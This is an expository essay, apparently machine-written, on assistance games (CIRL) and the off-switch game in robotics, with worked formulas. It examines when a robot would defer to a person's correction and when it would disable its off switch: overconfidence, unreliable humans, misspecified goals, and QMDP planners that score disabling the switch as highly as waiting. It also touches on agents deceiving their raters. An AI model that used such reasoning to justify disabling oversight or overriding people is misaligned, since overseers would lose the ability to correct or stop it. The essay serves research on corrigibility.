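# Assistance games in robotics: did the argument for accepting human correction survive?

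## Why a robot unsure of its objective might accept correction

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a robot who work towards a goal that only the person knows. Both receive the same reward, so the robot has no interests of its own that conflict with the person's. It has to learn the goal mostly from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave the model its standard form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and many papers still call the model CIRL, after that title.

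*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four authors, draws a consequence from the assistance game that applies well beyond household robots. Suppose a machine plans well enough to disable its own off switch. If it is unsure what the person wants, and the person is reasonably good at judging, it has a reason to leave the switch alone, because it would learn something from a press.

Robotics researchers have since used assistance games, or closely related models, for assistive devices, for machines that work alongside people, and for shared autonomy, in which a person's input and the robot's own decisions jointly control one machine. Whether the argument about the switch carried over to these uses depends on what the argument was and on what counts as accepting correction.

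### One reward, known to one player

The formal game lists what a planner needs. There is a set of world states s, a set of actions a_H for the person and another, a_R, for the robot. A rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. What turns this into an assistance game is the objective θ (theta), a hidden parameter that fixes the reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Chance draws θ and the starting state from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ; the robot does not. At each step both observe the state, choose their actions, see what the other chose and collect the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one per player, that makes the expected total

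E[ Σ γᵗ · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

as large as possible, where the sum runs over the time steps t.

In the original model, the robot maximises a reward it never observes directly. θ can be a place to go or an object to fetch, but it can also be a list of weights. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee to a table, where the weights represent, for example, how much keeping the cup upright matters relative to how close to the table the arm travels.

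The definition has held up well. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same ingredients for an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft. It traces the idea to CIRL and to the "hidden-goal" decision processes of Fern and co-workers, who modelled the person as part of the environment and not as a second player. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the objective change from round to round. It also lets the assistant see the reward after acting, which gives the assistant more information than it had in the original. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) treats CIRL, which has one person and one robot, as the base case of a wider family.

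The robot must plan without knowing the objective, and the usual model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An agent in a POMDP cannot see the whole state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possibilities, called its belief, and updates it after each observation. Here the hidden part of the state is θ and the observations are the person's actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that any CIRL game reduces to a POMDP for a single imaginary coordinator, with one hidden state for each combination of world state and objective. At least one optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember past actions as long as it keeps its belief up to date.

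The proof assumes that the coordinator can program both players in advance, but the paper acknowledges that nobody can program a person. In practice, designers model the person's behavior and look for the robot's best response to it, which is again a POMDP. POMDPs are still hard to solve, so working robots take shortcuts that affect how they respond to correction.

### Serving a reward without adopting it

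Inverse reinforcement learning, from which CIRL takes its name, means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, usually on the assumption that the person acts efficiently and as if alone. A robot could then adopt the inferred reward as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues object that if a robot did this after observing people's desire for coffee in the morning, it would want coffee itself, which would not help them. They therefore fix the robot's aim as the reward of the particular person it serves, whatever that turns out to be. Learning changes the robot's estimate of θ but not its aim.

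The difference between adopting a reward function and serving the person's reward matters at the off switch, because a machine that has adopted a reward function has a reason to protect it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argued in *Corrigibility* that an agent that maximises some utility function U will usually achieve more of U if it goes on maximising U. It therefore has an incentive to resist anyone who would change its goal, even if it knows that its programmers meant it to have a different one. A robot that serves the person's reward can instead treat its current estimate of that reward as a possible mistake.

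Another weakness of plain inverse reinforcement learning is that people who know a robot is learning from them have a reason to act differently than they would alone. The CIRL paper shows this with a toy task. A person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The person does better to make one of each, losing 0.02 now to gain about 4 later. Later work calls a person who acts this way pedagogic, and a robot that interprets actions on that assumption pragmatic. In such models, a shove or a button press can convey information as well as physically affect the robot.

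Uncertainty about θ gives a robot a reason to wait for the person only if the robot might learn more by waiting. If no further information is coming, its best plan is to act as though θ equals the average of its belief. In the paperclip task, a robot whose belief is spread evenly over values of θ from 0 to 1/3 behaves exactly like one that is certain θ is 1/6.

### The off-switch game

"The Off-Switch Game" traces the worry behind its model to a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing. In its modern form, the worry doesn't depend on machines having a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's four authors, says that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A machine with almost any fixed goal therefore has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it would then fall short of that goal.

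Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the situation to a single step. The robot has some action a in mind, and U stands for what the action is worth to the person. The person knows U. The robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- It acts at once and bypasses the person, for instance by disabling the switch. The payoff is U, good or bad.
- It switches itself off. The payoff is 0.
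- It proposes the action and waits. If the person lets it proceed, the payoff is U; if the person switches it off, the payoff is 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the person lets the action go ahead when it is worth U. The incentive to defer, Δ (delta), is the value the robot expects from waiting minus the value of its own best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

When Δ is positive, the robot does best to propose and wait. Δ is the smaller of what waiting gains over acting at once, E[−U·(1 − π(U))], and what it gains over switching off, E[U·π(U)].

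Theorem 1 assumes a person who never errs, allowing the action whenever U is at least zero and stopping it otherwise. Δ is then never negative. If the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only best choice. This is because the person stops only bad actions, so the robot still gets to take good ones and loses nothing by being stopped. A robot that is 99% confident the action is good has the same reason to wait as one that is 51% confident, but the reason is weaker.

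Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, restates an example from Russell. A robot called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her could be anywhere from −40 to 60, with all values equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice agrees, with an average value of 30, and a 40% chance that she refuses, so asking is worth 18. Asking is worth 8 more because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average. If the range instead runs from −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is still better, but only by 0.5, and Neth calculates that Rob does better to book without asking if Alice's answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

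Both papers compare the result to a classic theorem on the value of information, by which free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off in expectation. The argument depends on the person's choice tracking U, or what is good for that person. If the person pressed the switch at random, regardless of U, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U], which can never exceed the value of the better option between acting and stopping.

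### When the person makes mistakes

People make mistakes, and sometimes a robot should not defer to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler has poor judgement, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

To study the middle ground they assume a noisily rational person, one for whom better choices are more likely but mistakes happen, mostly when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Theorem 2 then splits the incentive in two:

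Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The term |μ|·Pr(C) is what the robot would expect to lose if overrulings happened at random. The opposing term is the robot's uncertainty, σ², multiplied by π′, the slope of π, which measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the real value of the action. If the person is no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, the slope is zero and uncertainty gives the robot no reason to wait for the person's decision. If the robot is nearly certain, σ² is close to zero and even a fairly good judge may not be worth waiting for.

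When the robot expects waiting for the person to turn out worse than deciding alone, it acts on its best guess of the plan's value. It goes ahead without asking if the mean of its estimate is positive, and switches itself off, which is harmless enough, if the mean is negative. The danger arises when the robot is confident that its plan is good and the person is unreliable, or only appears unreliable in the robot's model.

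The paper warns against making robots very unsure of everything. It simulates a designer who builds a robot for unknown customers and can set how uncertain the robot is. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. If it is overconfident, it is hard to correct. Extra doubt strengthens its incentive to wait but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose among, since it may no longer know which one to propose. The advice is sound but hard to follow, because designers who have already admitted that they cannot get the robot's objective right must still get its doubt right.

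The paper also acknowledges that its model is simple. It covers one decision, one person and one machine, with no penalty for disabling the switch. The person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. The paper notes that, given another source, a robot might disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model also assumes that the two players share exactly the same payoff, that asking carries no penalty and that the person knows everything the robot knows. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that the incentive to accept correction does not survive in a misspecified model, one that leaves out the truth about the person or the objective.

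### A worked example

The arithmetic is easier to see without bell curves, which aren't needed. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) showed in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that, for any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human errors, the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and how often the person judges correctly when the action is good and when it is bad.

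In an invented example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring to a faultless person has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action in the bad cases, which then yield zero. The incentive to defer is 6 − 2 = 4.

If the person errs 20% of the time on both good and bad actions, the robot's action is good and allowed with probability 0.6 × 0.8, and bad and allowed with probability 0.4 × 0.2. Deferring is then worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. At an error rate of 40%, it is worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting. Above that rate, the robot does better to ignore the person. If the robot is instead sure that the action is worth +10, deferring to a faultless person gains it nothing, and deferring to a fallible one lowers the expected value, from 10 to 8 at a 20% error rate.

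The table gives Δ for these beliefs and for one in between, a robot that is 90% sure.

| Person's error rate | Robot 60% sure the action is good | Robot 90% sure | Robot certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| 20% | +2 | −1 | −2 |
| 40% | 0 | −3 | −4 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | −1 | −4 | −5 |

The gain and the loss are equal in the table, so the robot defers as long as it expects the person to be wrong less often than it expects to be wrong itself. At 60% confidence, it defers if it expects the person to err less than 40% of the time. At 90% confidence, that limit falls to 10%. The rule applies whether or not the robot's confidence is justified.

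### Three things that "accepting correction" can mean

When someone grabs a robot's arm and the arm gives way, it could be for any of three largely unrelated reasons.

Accepting correction could mean learning from it, where the robot treats the intervention as evidence about θ and changes its behaviour. The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues does this. It builds the walls of a house too high, the player breaks one block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other surplus blocks itself. In the framework of Losey and colleagues, a robot that someone has pushed closer to one table will also pass closer to the next.

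A robot may accept correction because it is designed to yield, through a stop button, a compliant controller or a fixed rule, whatever it believes. The most common scheme for physical contact, impedance control, makes an arm behave like a spring and damper centred on its planned path. The arm yields when a person pushes it and returns to the plan when they let go. In shared control, the person and the arm trade the roles of leader and follower. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) observes that here, too, the user can correct the motion for the moment, but the robot does not learn from the correction. At the extreme, pulling a robot's plug overrides whatever it has decided, as Carey and Everitt point out in *Human Control* (2023).

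Alternatively, the robot could keep correction possible because it values the person's ability to intervene later. The off-switch argument concerns this case. The game ends when the person presses the switch, so the robot cannot use what it learns from the press. It has a reason to wait even before the press, because the decision is better left to whoever has the better information.

Learning and keeping correction possible are easy to confuse because both start from uncertainty about θ, but Neth uses the hotel example to distinguish them. Hearing Alice's answer could never hurt Rob if Rob could still choose freely, but deferring can, because Rob is then bound to her answer. A robot may thus take in every correction and still prefer to make the final decision itself. Learning can even weaken the incentive to defer, which shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes more certain. In the worked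 example, moving from 60% to 90% confidence cuts the error rate that the robot will tolerate by three quarters.

Theorists tend to underrate robots that are simply built to yield. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to make a simple agent shut down at the press of a button. The problem they describe arises when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it or building a successor without one. The button may be enough for a machine that can do none of these things.

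Safety researchers call all this corrigibility, but they use the word in different senses. Soares and colleagues introduced it with four demands: an agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, should not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for agents that allow a person to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires that an agent shut down on request and not try to prevent the request, and sets aside the repair and preservation of safety measures as further demands. Carey and Everitt separate obedience, meaning that the system shuts down when asked, from vigilance, meaning that the person asks whenever shutdown is needed. They credit CIRL with meeting all four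 original demands in some toy problems, though not when people are less rational or priors are inaccurate.

Soares and colleagues doubted from the start that uncertainty would be enough. Their example is a machine built to maximise people's inner satisfaction but unsure what produces it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but they would still expect it to resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people. The machine is unsure only how to achieve a mistaken goal, so nothing it learned would correct the goal. Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that their robot aims at what the person actually values, not at a stand-in such as satisfaction. But somebody has to specify which objectives the robot considers possible, and the reply depends on how well that list covers what the person values.

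There are three separate tests for any claim that a robot accepts correction. The robot has learned from a correction if its behaviour reflects it after the person lets go. It yields by design if it would have given way regardless of what it believed. Whether it keeps correction possible is the hardest to observe, because the robot must have an available action that would prevent further correction, and must count the loss of the person's later judgement against taking that action. If it has no such action, its good behaviour while being corrected doesn't show whether it would keep correction possible.

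## What robotics papers say they use the framework for

Robots that guess a person's goal in order to help came before the assistance game. By 2016, researchers had spent years building them, mainly to make robot arms easier to steer. So to tell whether robotics researchers later dropped the off-switch argument, we first need to know whether they ever adopted it.

### Goal inference before 2016

A joystick often has fewer degrees of freedom than the robot arm it controls. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) point out in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* that this makes the arm tedious to operate and many goals impossible to achieve. If the robot could tell which object the user wanted, it could do part of the reaching itself.

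Many earlier systems predicted the most likely goal and then assisted with that goal alone, an approach that Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-blend. In a version that Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa published in 2013, the robot combines the person's input with its own plan, and gives its plan more weight as it becomes more confident in the prediction. Dragan later co-wrote both of the 2016 papers on assistance games and the off switch.

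On a cluttered table, it is hard to predict which object a person wants, so the robot of Javdani and colleagues helps with all the possible goals at once, weighted by their probability. If moving forward brings the hand closer to both of two cups, the robot moves forward before it has determined which cup the person wants. The model is a POMDP in which the goal is hidden, which makes it the robot's half of an assistance game. The model leaves out the person's half because it assumes that people act "without knowledge of assistance", so they never choose an action in order to teach the robot something.

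The aim was to let people finish tasks faster and with less input, but the paper also discusses something close to correction. The robot's cost function can depend on the person's joystick input, so a designer can penalise the robot for departing from the person's command. Javdani and colleagues justify this with earlier findings that users like to keep control. The researchers also prefer a planning method under which the robot "will not oppose the user to gather information", because they expect people would find constant querying frustrating.

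A robot penalized for overriding the joystick has a reason to go along with the person, but unlike in the off-switch game, that reason doesn't depend on who knows better. The penalty reflects how much people dislike being overridden. The designer sets its size, which stays the same whether the robot is probably right or probably wrong.

Outside robotics, Fern and Tadepalli studied a software assistant that suggests actions, which the user accepts or rejects. Javdani and colleagues report that choosing the best suggestion is intractable in general, even in this simple setting, but that a greedy assistant falls short of the best possible one by only a limited amount. The setup resembles the off-switch game with one of the robot's three choices, acting without asking, removed. Because the veto is built into the interface, Fern and Tadepalli did not need to argue that the assistant should respect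 it.

This history makes it harder to say that robotics "narrowed" the framework by dropping an argument about correction and keeping only goal inference, because goal inference for assistance came first. The CIRL paper gave it a more general form, with a person who may teach as well as act, and the off-switch paper added a safety argument. Laidlaw and colleagues now list both the 2013 and the 2015 work among early, small-scale assistance games. The label fits the mathematics, but the earlier researchers could hardly have abandoned an argument that nobody had yet made in this form. A later paper that infers goals in order to help may be continuing their work.

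Several people who made the safety argument later left it out of their robotics papers, and the charge of narrowing is stronger against them.

### Five papers that cite CIRL

Five papers from 2018 to 2025 use the framework in quite different ways. Two aim to solve assistance games at a larger scale. In one, a robot arm learns from physical contact with a person. The other two take their setting from CIRL but reject the idea of inferring what the person wants. These papers were hand-picked, so counts based on them don't describe the field as a whole.

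The five papers also come disproportionately from people who knew the off-switch argument well. Dragan is an author of at least four. Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote the 2016 papers with her, each appear on at least one, so if the argument is missing from this work, unfamiliarity doesn't explain why.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the original safety motive. They warn that a machine with the wrong goal can do harm, which tends to grow with the machine's abilities. People are bad at stating the right goal. Customers give mistaken instructions, and designers choose reward functions that are simple but wrong. A robot that shares the person's reward, they write, has "an incentive to mitigate and avoid unintended consequences".

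The paper illustrates this with a kitchen. A person wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, made from one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. The robot doesn't know which, and the person can't tell it. At each step, each of them adds one ingredient or nothing, and both score a point if they end up with the right meal.

Neither player can remove an ingredient or stop the other, so if the robot adds a tomato when the person wanted a sandwich, the meal is spoiled. The robot can avoid such mistakes only by understanding the person early, and the paper's technical contribution, a much faster way of solving the game, helps it do that. This is a reasonable approach to the problem of wrong objectives, but because the person cannot intervene, the example cannot show whether the robot would let them.

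Laidlaw and colleagues also combine helpfulness with safety, but they address a different danger, deception. They offer assistance games as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI assistants on people's ratings of their responses. RLHF can reward an assistant for fooling its raters, and it gives the assistant little reason to ask what the user meant. The paper's introduction says that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, encourage the assistant to resolve its uncertainty by interacting with the user, and produce assistants whose actions complement the user's.

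The first advantage overlaps with corrigibility in the broad sense used by Soares and colleagues, which requires that an agent not deceive its programmers. The reasoning is that the assistant's reward depends on what the user really wants, not on the user's rating, so it gains nothing from undeserved approval. For the same reason, disapproval alone doesn't deter it. It treats a user's objection mainly as evidence about the goal, so whether it listens depends on how much it thinks it still has to learn.

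Laidlaw and colleagues say that their Minecraft assistant's learning from corrections emerged from training without being a goal of it. They present it as a welcome result, not as a reason for choosing the framework.

Correction is central to Losey and colleagues' paper. They object that a robot arm that merely yields "remains confident that its original trajectory is the correct way" to do the task. CIRL has only a small part in the paper. They describe it in a footnote as the most general model of physical interaction between people and robots, then work with a simpler POMDP.

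The paper draws more on older robotics. Losey and colleagues present their method as extending the goal inference of Dragan and Srinivasa, and of a later version of the Javdani work, from unknown destinations to unknown preferences in general. Methods from 2006 and 2015 already let a person correct a robot's path so that it did better on its next attempt. The new robot improves during the same attempt, but its learning rule is a special case of the older ones and could have been developed without any knowledge of assistance games.

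Safety has yet another meaning here: the arm should not hurt the person touching it. A compliant controller ensures this, whatever the robot has learned. The reward function also subtracts a penalty for the person's physical effort, because the robot "should not rely on human guidance". A correction is worth making because it spares the person further corrections. For a robot that carries coffee, this is surely what most people would want. But the off-switch argument values the person's ability to intervene, while this reward function penalizes each intervention. A person could easily want both to be able to intervene and to rarely need to, and the paper formalizes only the second of these wishes.

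### Helping without guessing the goal

The remaining two papers cite CIRL but depart from its central idea. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, use CIRL to define assistance but object that inferring the person's reward can fail. People don't always act as the robot's model predicts, and their goal may not be among those the robot considers. A robot that guesses wrong can be worse than no help at all. In their simulation, the robot sometimes pushes a heavy block onto the spot the person is trying to reach.

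Du and colleagues propose that the robot should increase the person's empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable future states that person can bring about. In their example, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway. A robot could carry the person to the other end, or it could move the objects and let the person walk. Moving the objects helps even if the robot doesn't know where the person is going. Du and colleagues say that this "preserves the person's autonomy", and they hope it will guard against assistants that are "overly helpful, but constricting".

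Their proposal is closer to keeping correction possible than anything in the other three papers, since the robot directly values what the person will be able to do later. But it doesn't come from the off-switch argument, which depends on the robot's uncertainty. The designer adds the person's empowerment to the robot's reward, so it counts no matter how confident the robot is.

The two ideas also protect different things. Empowerment measures control over the surroundings, which need not include control over the robot. Du and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained a software copilot to help people land a simulated spacecraft. If they gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the pilot, who wanted to land, and hover instead, because a hovering craft is stable and easy to steer.

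*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) takes its setting and notation from CIRL and develops the same alternative for more complicated environments. It is motivated by safety as well as helpfulness, because even a slightly wrong reward function can make an assistant directly harmful, and a method that doesn't model the person's reward avoids some of that danger. The paper also describes new risks. People often want things that reduce their options. For example, a couple who have a child can no longer travel as freely, so an assistant that maximised their options might get in the way of their having one. Someone also has to decide whose empowerment counts, and a user could change a sign in the formula to build a machine that reduces an opponent's empowerment.

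A robot that maximises a person's empowerment could have a reason to protect its own off switch or a reason to resist its use. Disabling the switch would lower the person's empowerment by ruling out every future in which the robot is off. But switching off a useful robot would also leave the person able to do less. Which effect is larger depends on the situation and on how the designers measure empowerment.

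The table compares the stated motives of the five papers.

| Paper | What it cites CIRL for | Reason for the approach | Is accepting correction an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | The game they set out to solve | Both: to help, and to avoid harm from wrong objectives | No, the robot should understand the person early |
| Du and colleagues | A definition of assistance | Help that leaves the person autonomous | Not directly, though the person's control is |
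| Losey and colleagues | The most general model, in a footnote | Help: better performance for less effort | Yes, in the sense of learning from it |
| *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* | Setting and notation | Both: to help, and to avoid harm from a misread objective | Not directly, though the person's influence is |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | The framework they scale up | Both: to help, and to remove the incentive to deceive | No, it emerges in training |

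The goal in all five papers is to make machines more helpful, and three also give a safety reason. One explicitly aims for machines to accept correction, in the sense of learning from it. None of the introductions mentions an off switch or discusses why a robot would let someone use one. Losey and colleagues and Du and colleagues cite the CIRL paper but not "The Off-Switch Game". With so few papers, one or two more could change the proportions. Still, it is striking that people who helped write the off-switch argument, or worked closely with those who did, introduced their later work on assistance without mentioning it.

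These papers may have left out the argument for accepting human correction because they didn't need it. A kitchen game has no off switch, and a person standing next to a robot arm can usually stop it regardless of what it has computed. Papers also normally justify only their own contributions. The omission is weak evidence that the authors had stopped believing the argument, but it does mean that these papers neither relied on it nor tested it.

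### Deference without the citation

Whether a paper cites CIRL or "The Off-Switch Game" is a poor guide to whether its robot defers to people. Three papers on closely related problems cite neither, yet each deals with the person's right to intervene more directly than most of the five papers above.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell, Srinivasa and Dragan study people who don't yet know what they want, such as someone trying out different ways of arranging a desk. They model this as a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options and can learn their payoffs only by trying them. The person picks an option, the robot intercepts the choice and may substitute another, and the person sees the result.

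This departs from a basic assumption of the assistance game, because here the person doesn't know the objective either. That weakens the off-switch argument, which relies on the person knowing better than the robot. Chan and colleagues accordingly give their robot full power to override the person, and treat this as a benefit because the robot can introduce people to options they would never have tried and compensate for their slips. The model doesn't account for whether the person would mind being overridden.

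In one variant, the robot moves first and either acts or lets the person act. It can observe the person's choices only by giving up its turn, so this is one of the clearest cases of a robot deferring to get information. The robot that Chan and colleagues trained first tries the options on the person's behalf, then gives up control because it is uncertain and watches what the person picks. It takes control back in the final rounds, once it has learned enough. A robot that follows the reasoning of the off-switch game would have the same reason to take over.

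The second paper, *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, is as committed to learning from people's interventions as the work of Losey and colleagues. It describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time, and steering it away from the water also squeezes the bag. A robot that interpreted each push separately would conclude that the person wanted the bag squeezed. The paper proposes interpreting the pushes together so that the robot infers the person's objective more accurately. This proposal draws on research on physical interaction and inverse reinforcement learning, and does not rely on a theory of why a robot should accept a push at all.

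The robot in *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) comes closest to the behaviour the off-switch argument recommends. It is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people who need help with everyday tasks such as opening a fridge. It learns by watching the same person do the same things many times, and it "returns control when unsure". The researchers state this as an aim and tested in a user study whether the robot achieved it.

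Their reason is practical. Many assistive arms work from a fixed list of goals. If the fridge isn't on the list and the user steers towards it, the robot treats this as a mistake and pulls the arm towards a goal that is on the list, however often the user tries again. This is the kind of misspecified model Carey warned about. Greater confidence in the list makes the robot resist correction more.

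Jonnavittula and colleagues address this with a component that checks whether the user's current behaviour resembles anything the robot has seen before. If it doesn't, the robot reduces its own share of control. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, this one never estimates whether the person's judgement is better than its own. It only has to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, which it can do even if it has never represented the right goal. But a familiar situation can still call for something new, and then the robot will confidently help with the wrong task. In one of their studies, the researchers limited this risk by capping the robot's weight in the shared command at 0.6, however confident it became.

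## How the algorithms on robots treat uncertainty

A robot has an incentive to defer only if its planner compares letting the person decide with deciding alone, using a belief that still contains some doubt. Exact planning does this automatically, but it is far too slow for an arm that must choose a new motion many times a second. Engineers use faster methods instead, and the off-switch argument may not hold for those methods.

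### Planning as if doubt were about to end

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) fully developed the 2015 idea of helping with several goals at once. The robot keeps a probability for each goal the user might have, such as each bite of food on a plate. It assumes that the user is noisily rational and that they don't take its help into account, so it treats each joystick input as evidence for the goals that the input serves efficiently.

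The robot updates its belief using only these inputs, not the arm's movement. Otherwise it could steer towards the goal it already favoured, treat that movement as further evidence for the goal, and become overconfident. The user would then have to overcome that overconfidence.

To choose its own motion, the robot should in principle consider every way its belief might develop. Hindsight optimization, another name for the QMDP approximation, avoids this. For each goal separately, the planner works out what finishing the task would cost if the robot knew the goal. It then averages these costs:

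Q(b, u, a) = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, u, a)

The sum is over the goals g, b(g) is the robot's current probability for each goal, x is the arm's position, u is the user's input and a is the robot's motion. The robot picks the motion with the lowest average cost. This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, whatever the robot does, so the real cost is at least as high as this estimate.

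The robot's uncertainty about the goal still affects its current motion, which is why it can move towards two cups at once. But the planner ignores how a motion affects what the robot will learn later, so the robot never acts to gain information.

Javdani and colleagues see this as a drawback in general but a good fit for joystick control, where the user steers all the time and the robot gets information without any effort. This defence is sound only as long as the robot's own actions have little effect on how much it learns from the person, and disabling an off switch would have a large effect.

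In their experiments, Javdani and colleagues simplified further by computing each cost as though the user were about to stop giving input and the robot would finish the task alone. This let them update the assistance 50 times a second and avoid relying on a model of the user's future behaviour that might have been wrong. It also means that the planner assigns no value to the user's later input. The user keeps some control because the designers add the joystick command to the robot's own motion at every step, not because the planner's calculation favours preserving it.

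Other robots that work around people rely on the same shortcut. *SHARP* (2021), which presents a planner for safe interaction, describes the drawback as "losing the ability to account for future uncertainties". The planner limits this drawback by using the QMDP values only to estimate costs at the end of its planning horizon.

### What happens to the off switch

Neither Javdani and colleagues nor Losey and colleagues apply the approximation to an off switch, but the invented example from the off-switch game can be extended to include it. In that example, the action was worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and waiting for a person who makes no mistakes was worth 6.

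The robot could also disable the switch first and decide one step later. Because the person can no longer intervene, the robot learns nothing in between and still has its 60/40 belief when it decides. Its best choice is then to act, for an expected value of 2, which is 4 less than the expected value of waiting for the person.

A QMDP planner gets a different answer because it assumes that the robot will know the truth at the next step, even if it disables the switch and nobody is left to reveal it. A robot that knew the truth would act in the good cases and hold back in the bad ones, so disabling the switch scores 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as waiting. The robot therefore has no reason to keep the switch.

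The same thing happens with any belief. For a faultless person, the incentive to defer is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the value of deciding with full knowledge, and the second is the value of deciding from the robot's current belief. Hindsight optimization swaps the order of the expectation and the choice of the best action, which turns the second term into the first, so their difference is always zero.

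When waiting and disabling the switch are tied, the robot could leave the switch alone, but almost anything can break the tie. If the person errs 20% of the time, for example, waiting is worth 4, while the planner still gives disabling the switch a score of 6. The robot disables the switch expecting to gain 2, but actually loses 2.

### Learning from a push

Losey and colleagues start from a richer model for their robot arm, in which the hidden objective θ is a list of weights on task features rather than a single goal. To make this run in real time, they apply QMDP, replace the belief about θ with its single most probable value, and plan one whole path at a time instead of a response to every situation. Because of QMDP, the robot plans as if it would complete the task alone and receive no corrections.

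When someone does push the arm, two separate mechanisms respond. The impedance controller sets the motor torques:

u_r = K · (q_r − q) + B · (q̇_r − q̇)

The arm's actual joint angles are q, the planned angles are q_r, and a dot means speed. The designer chooses the stiffness K and the damping B. A lower K makes the arm give way more easily. Nothing in the formula depends on the robot's confidence or its estimate of the person's reliability.

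Meanwhile, the learning software treats the push as a hint about the whole path. It spreads the push smoothly along the planned path ξ_r to obtain ξ_h, the path that the person presumably wanted. It then compares the two and corrects its estimate of the weights, θ̂:

new θ̂ = old θ̂ + α · (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets the size of the step. If the person's path has more of a feature than the robot's, the weight on that feature goes up.

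In an example with made-up numbers, the robot carrying a mug of coffee too high above a table starts with a planned path that scores 2 for closeness to the table. Someone pushes the arm down, and the path implied by the push scores 5. With α at 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 0.1 × (5 − 2) = 0.3. The robot replans with the new weights and stays lower for the rest of the trip without anyone holding it down.

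The same push may also accidentally tip the mug. If the score for keeping it upright falls from 9 to 8, the weight on that feature drops by 0.1, and the robot learns that the person minds spills a little less. Losey and colleagues therefore propose a variant that updates only the weight of the feature that the push changed most, here closeness to the table. They simulated a noisy user who tended to pull the cup towards their body by accident. On average, this user had to correct the original version during 5.24 time steps and the variant during 3.56.

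The arm also resists a little on purpose. Losey and colleagues plan each new path from the original starting point, because planning from wherever the person has moved the arm would remove the resistance. The person can feel from the resistance where the robot is heading, and so whether it needs another push. This makes the arm easier to correct than one that yielded completely.

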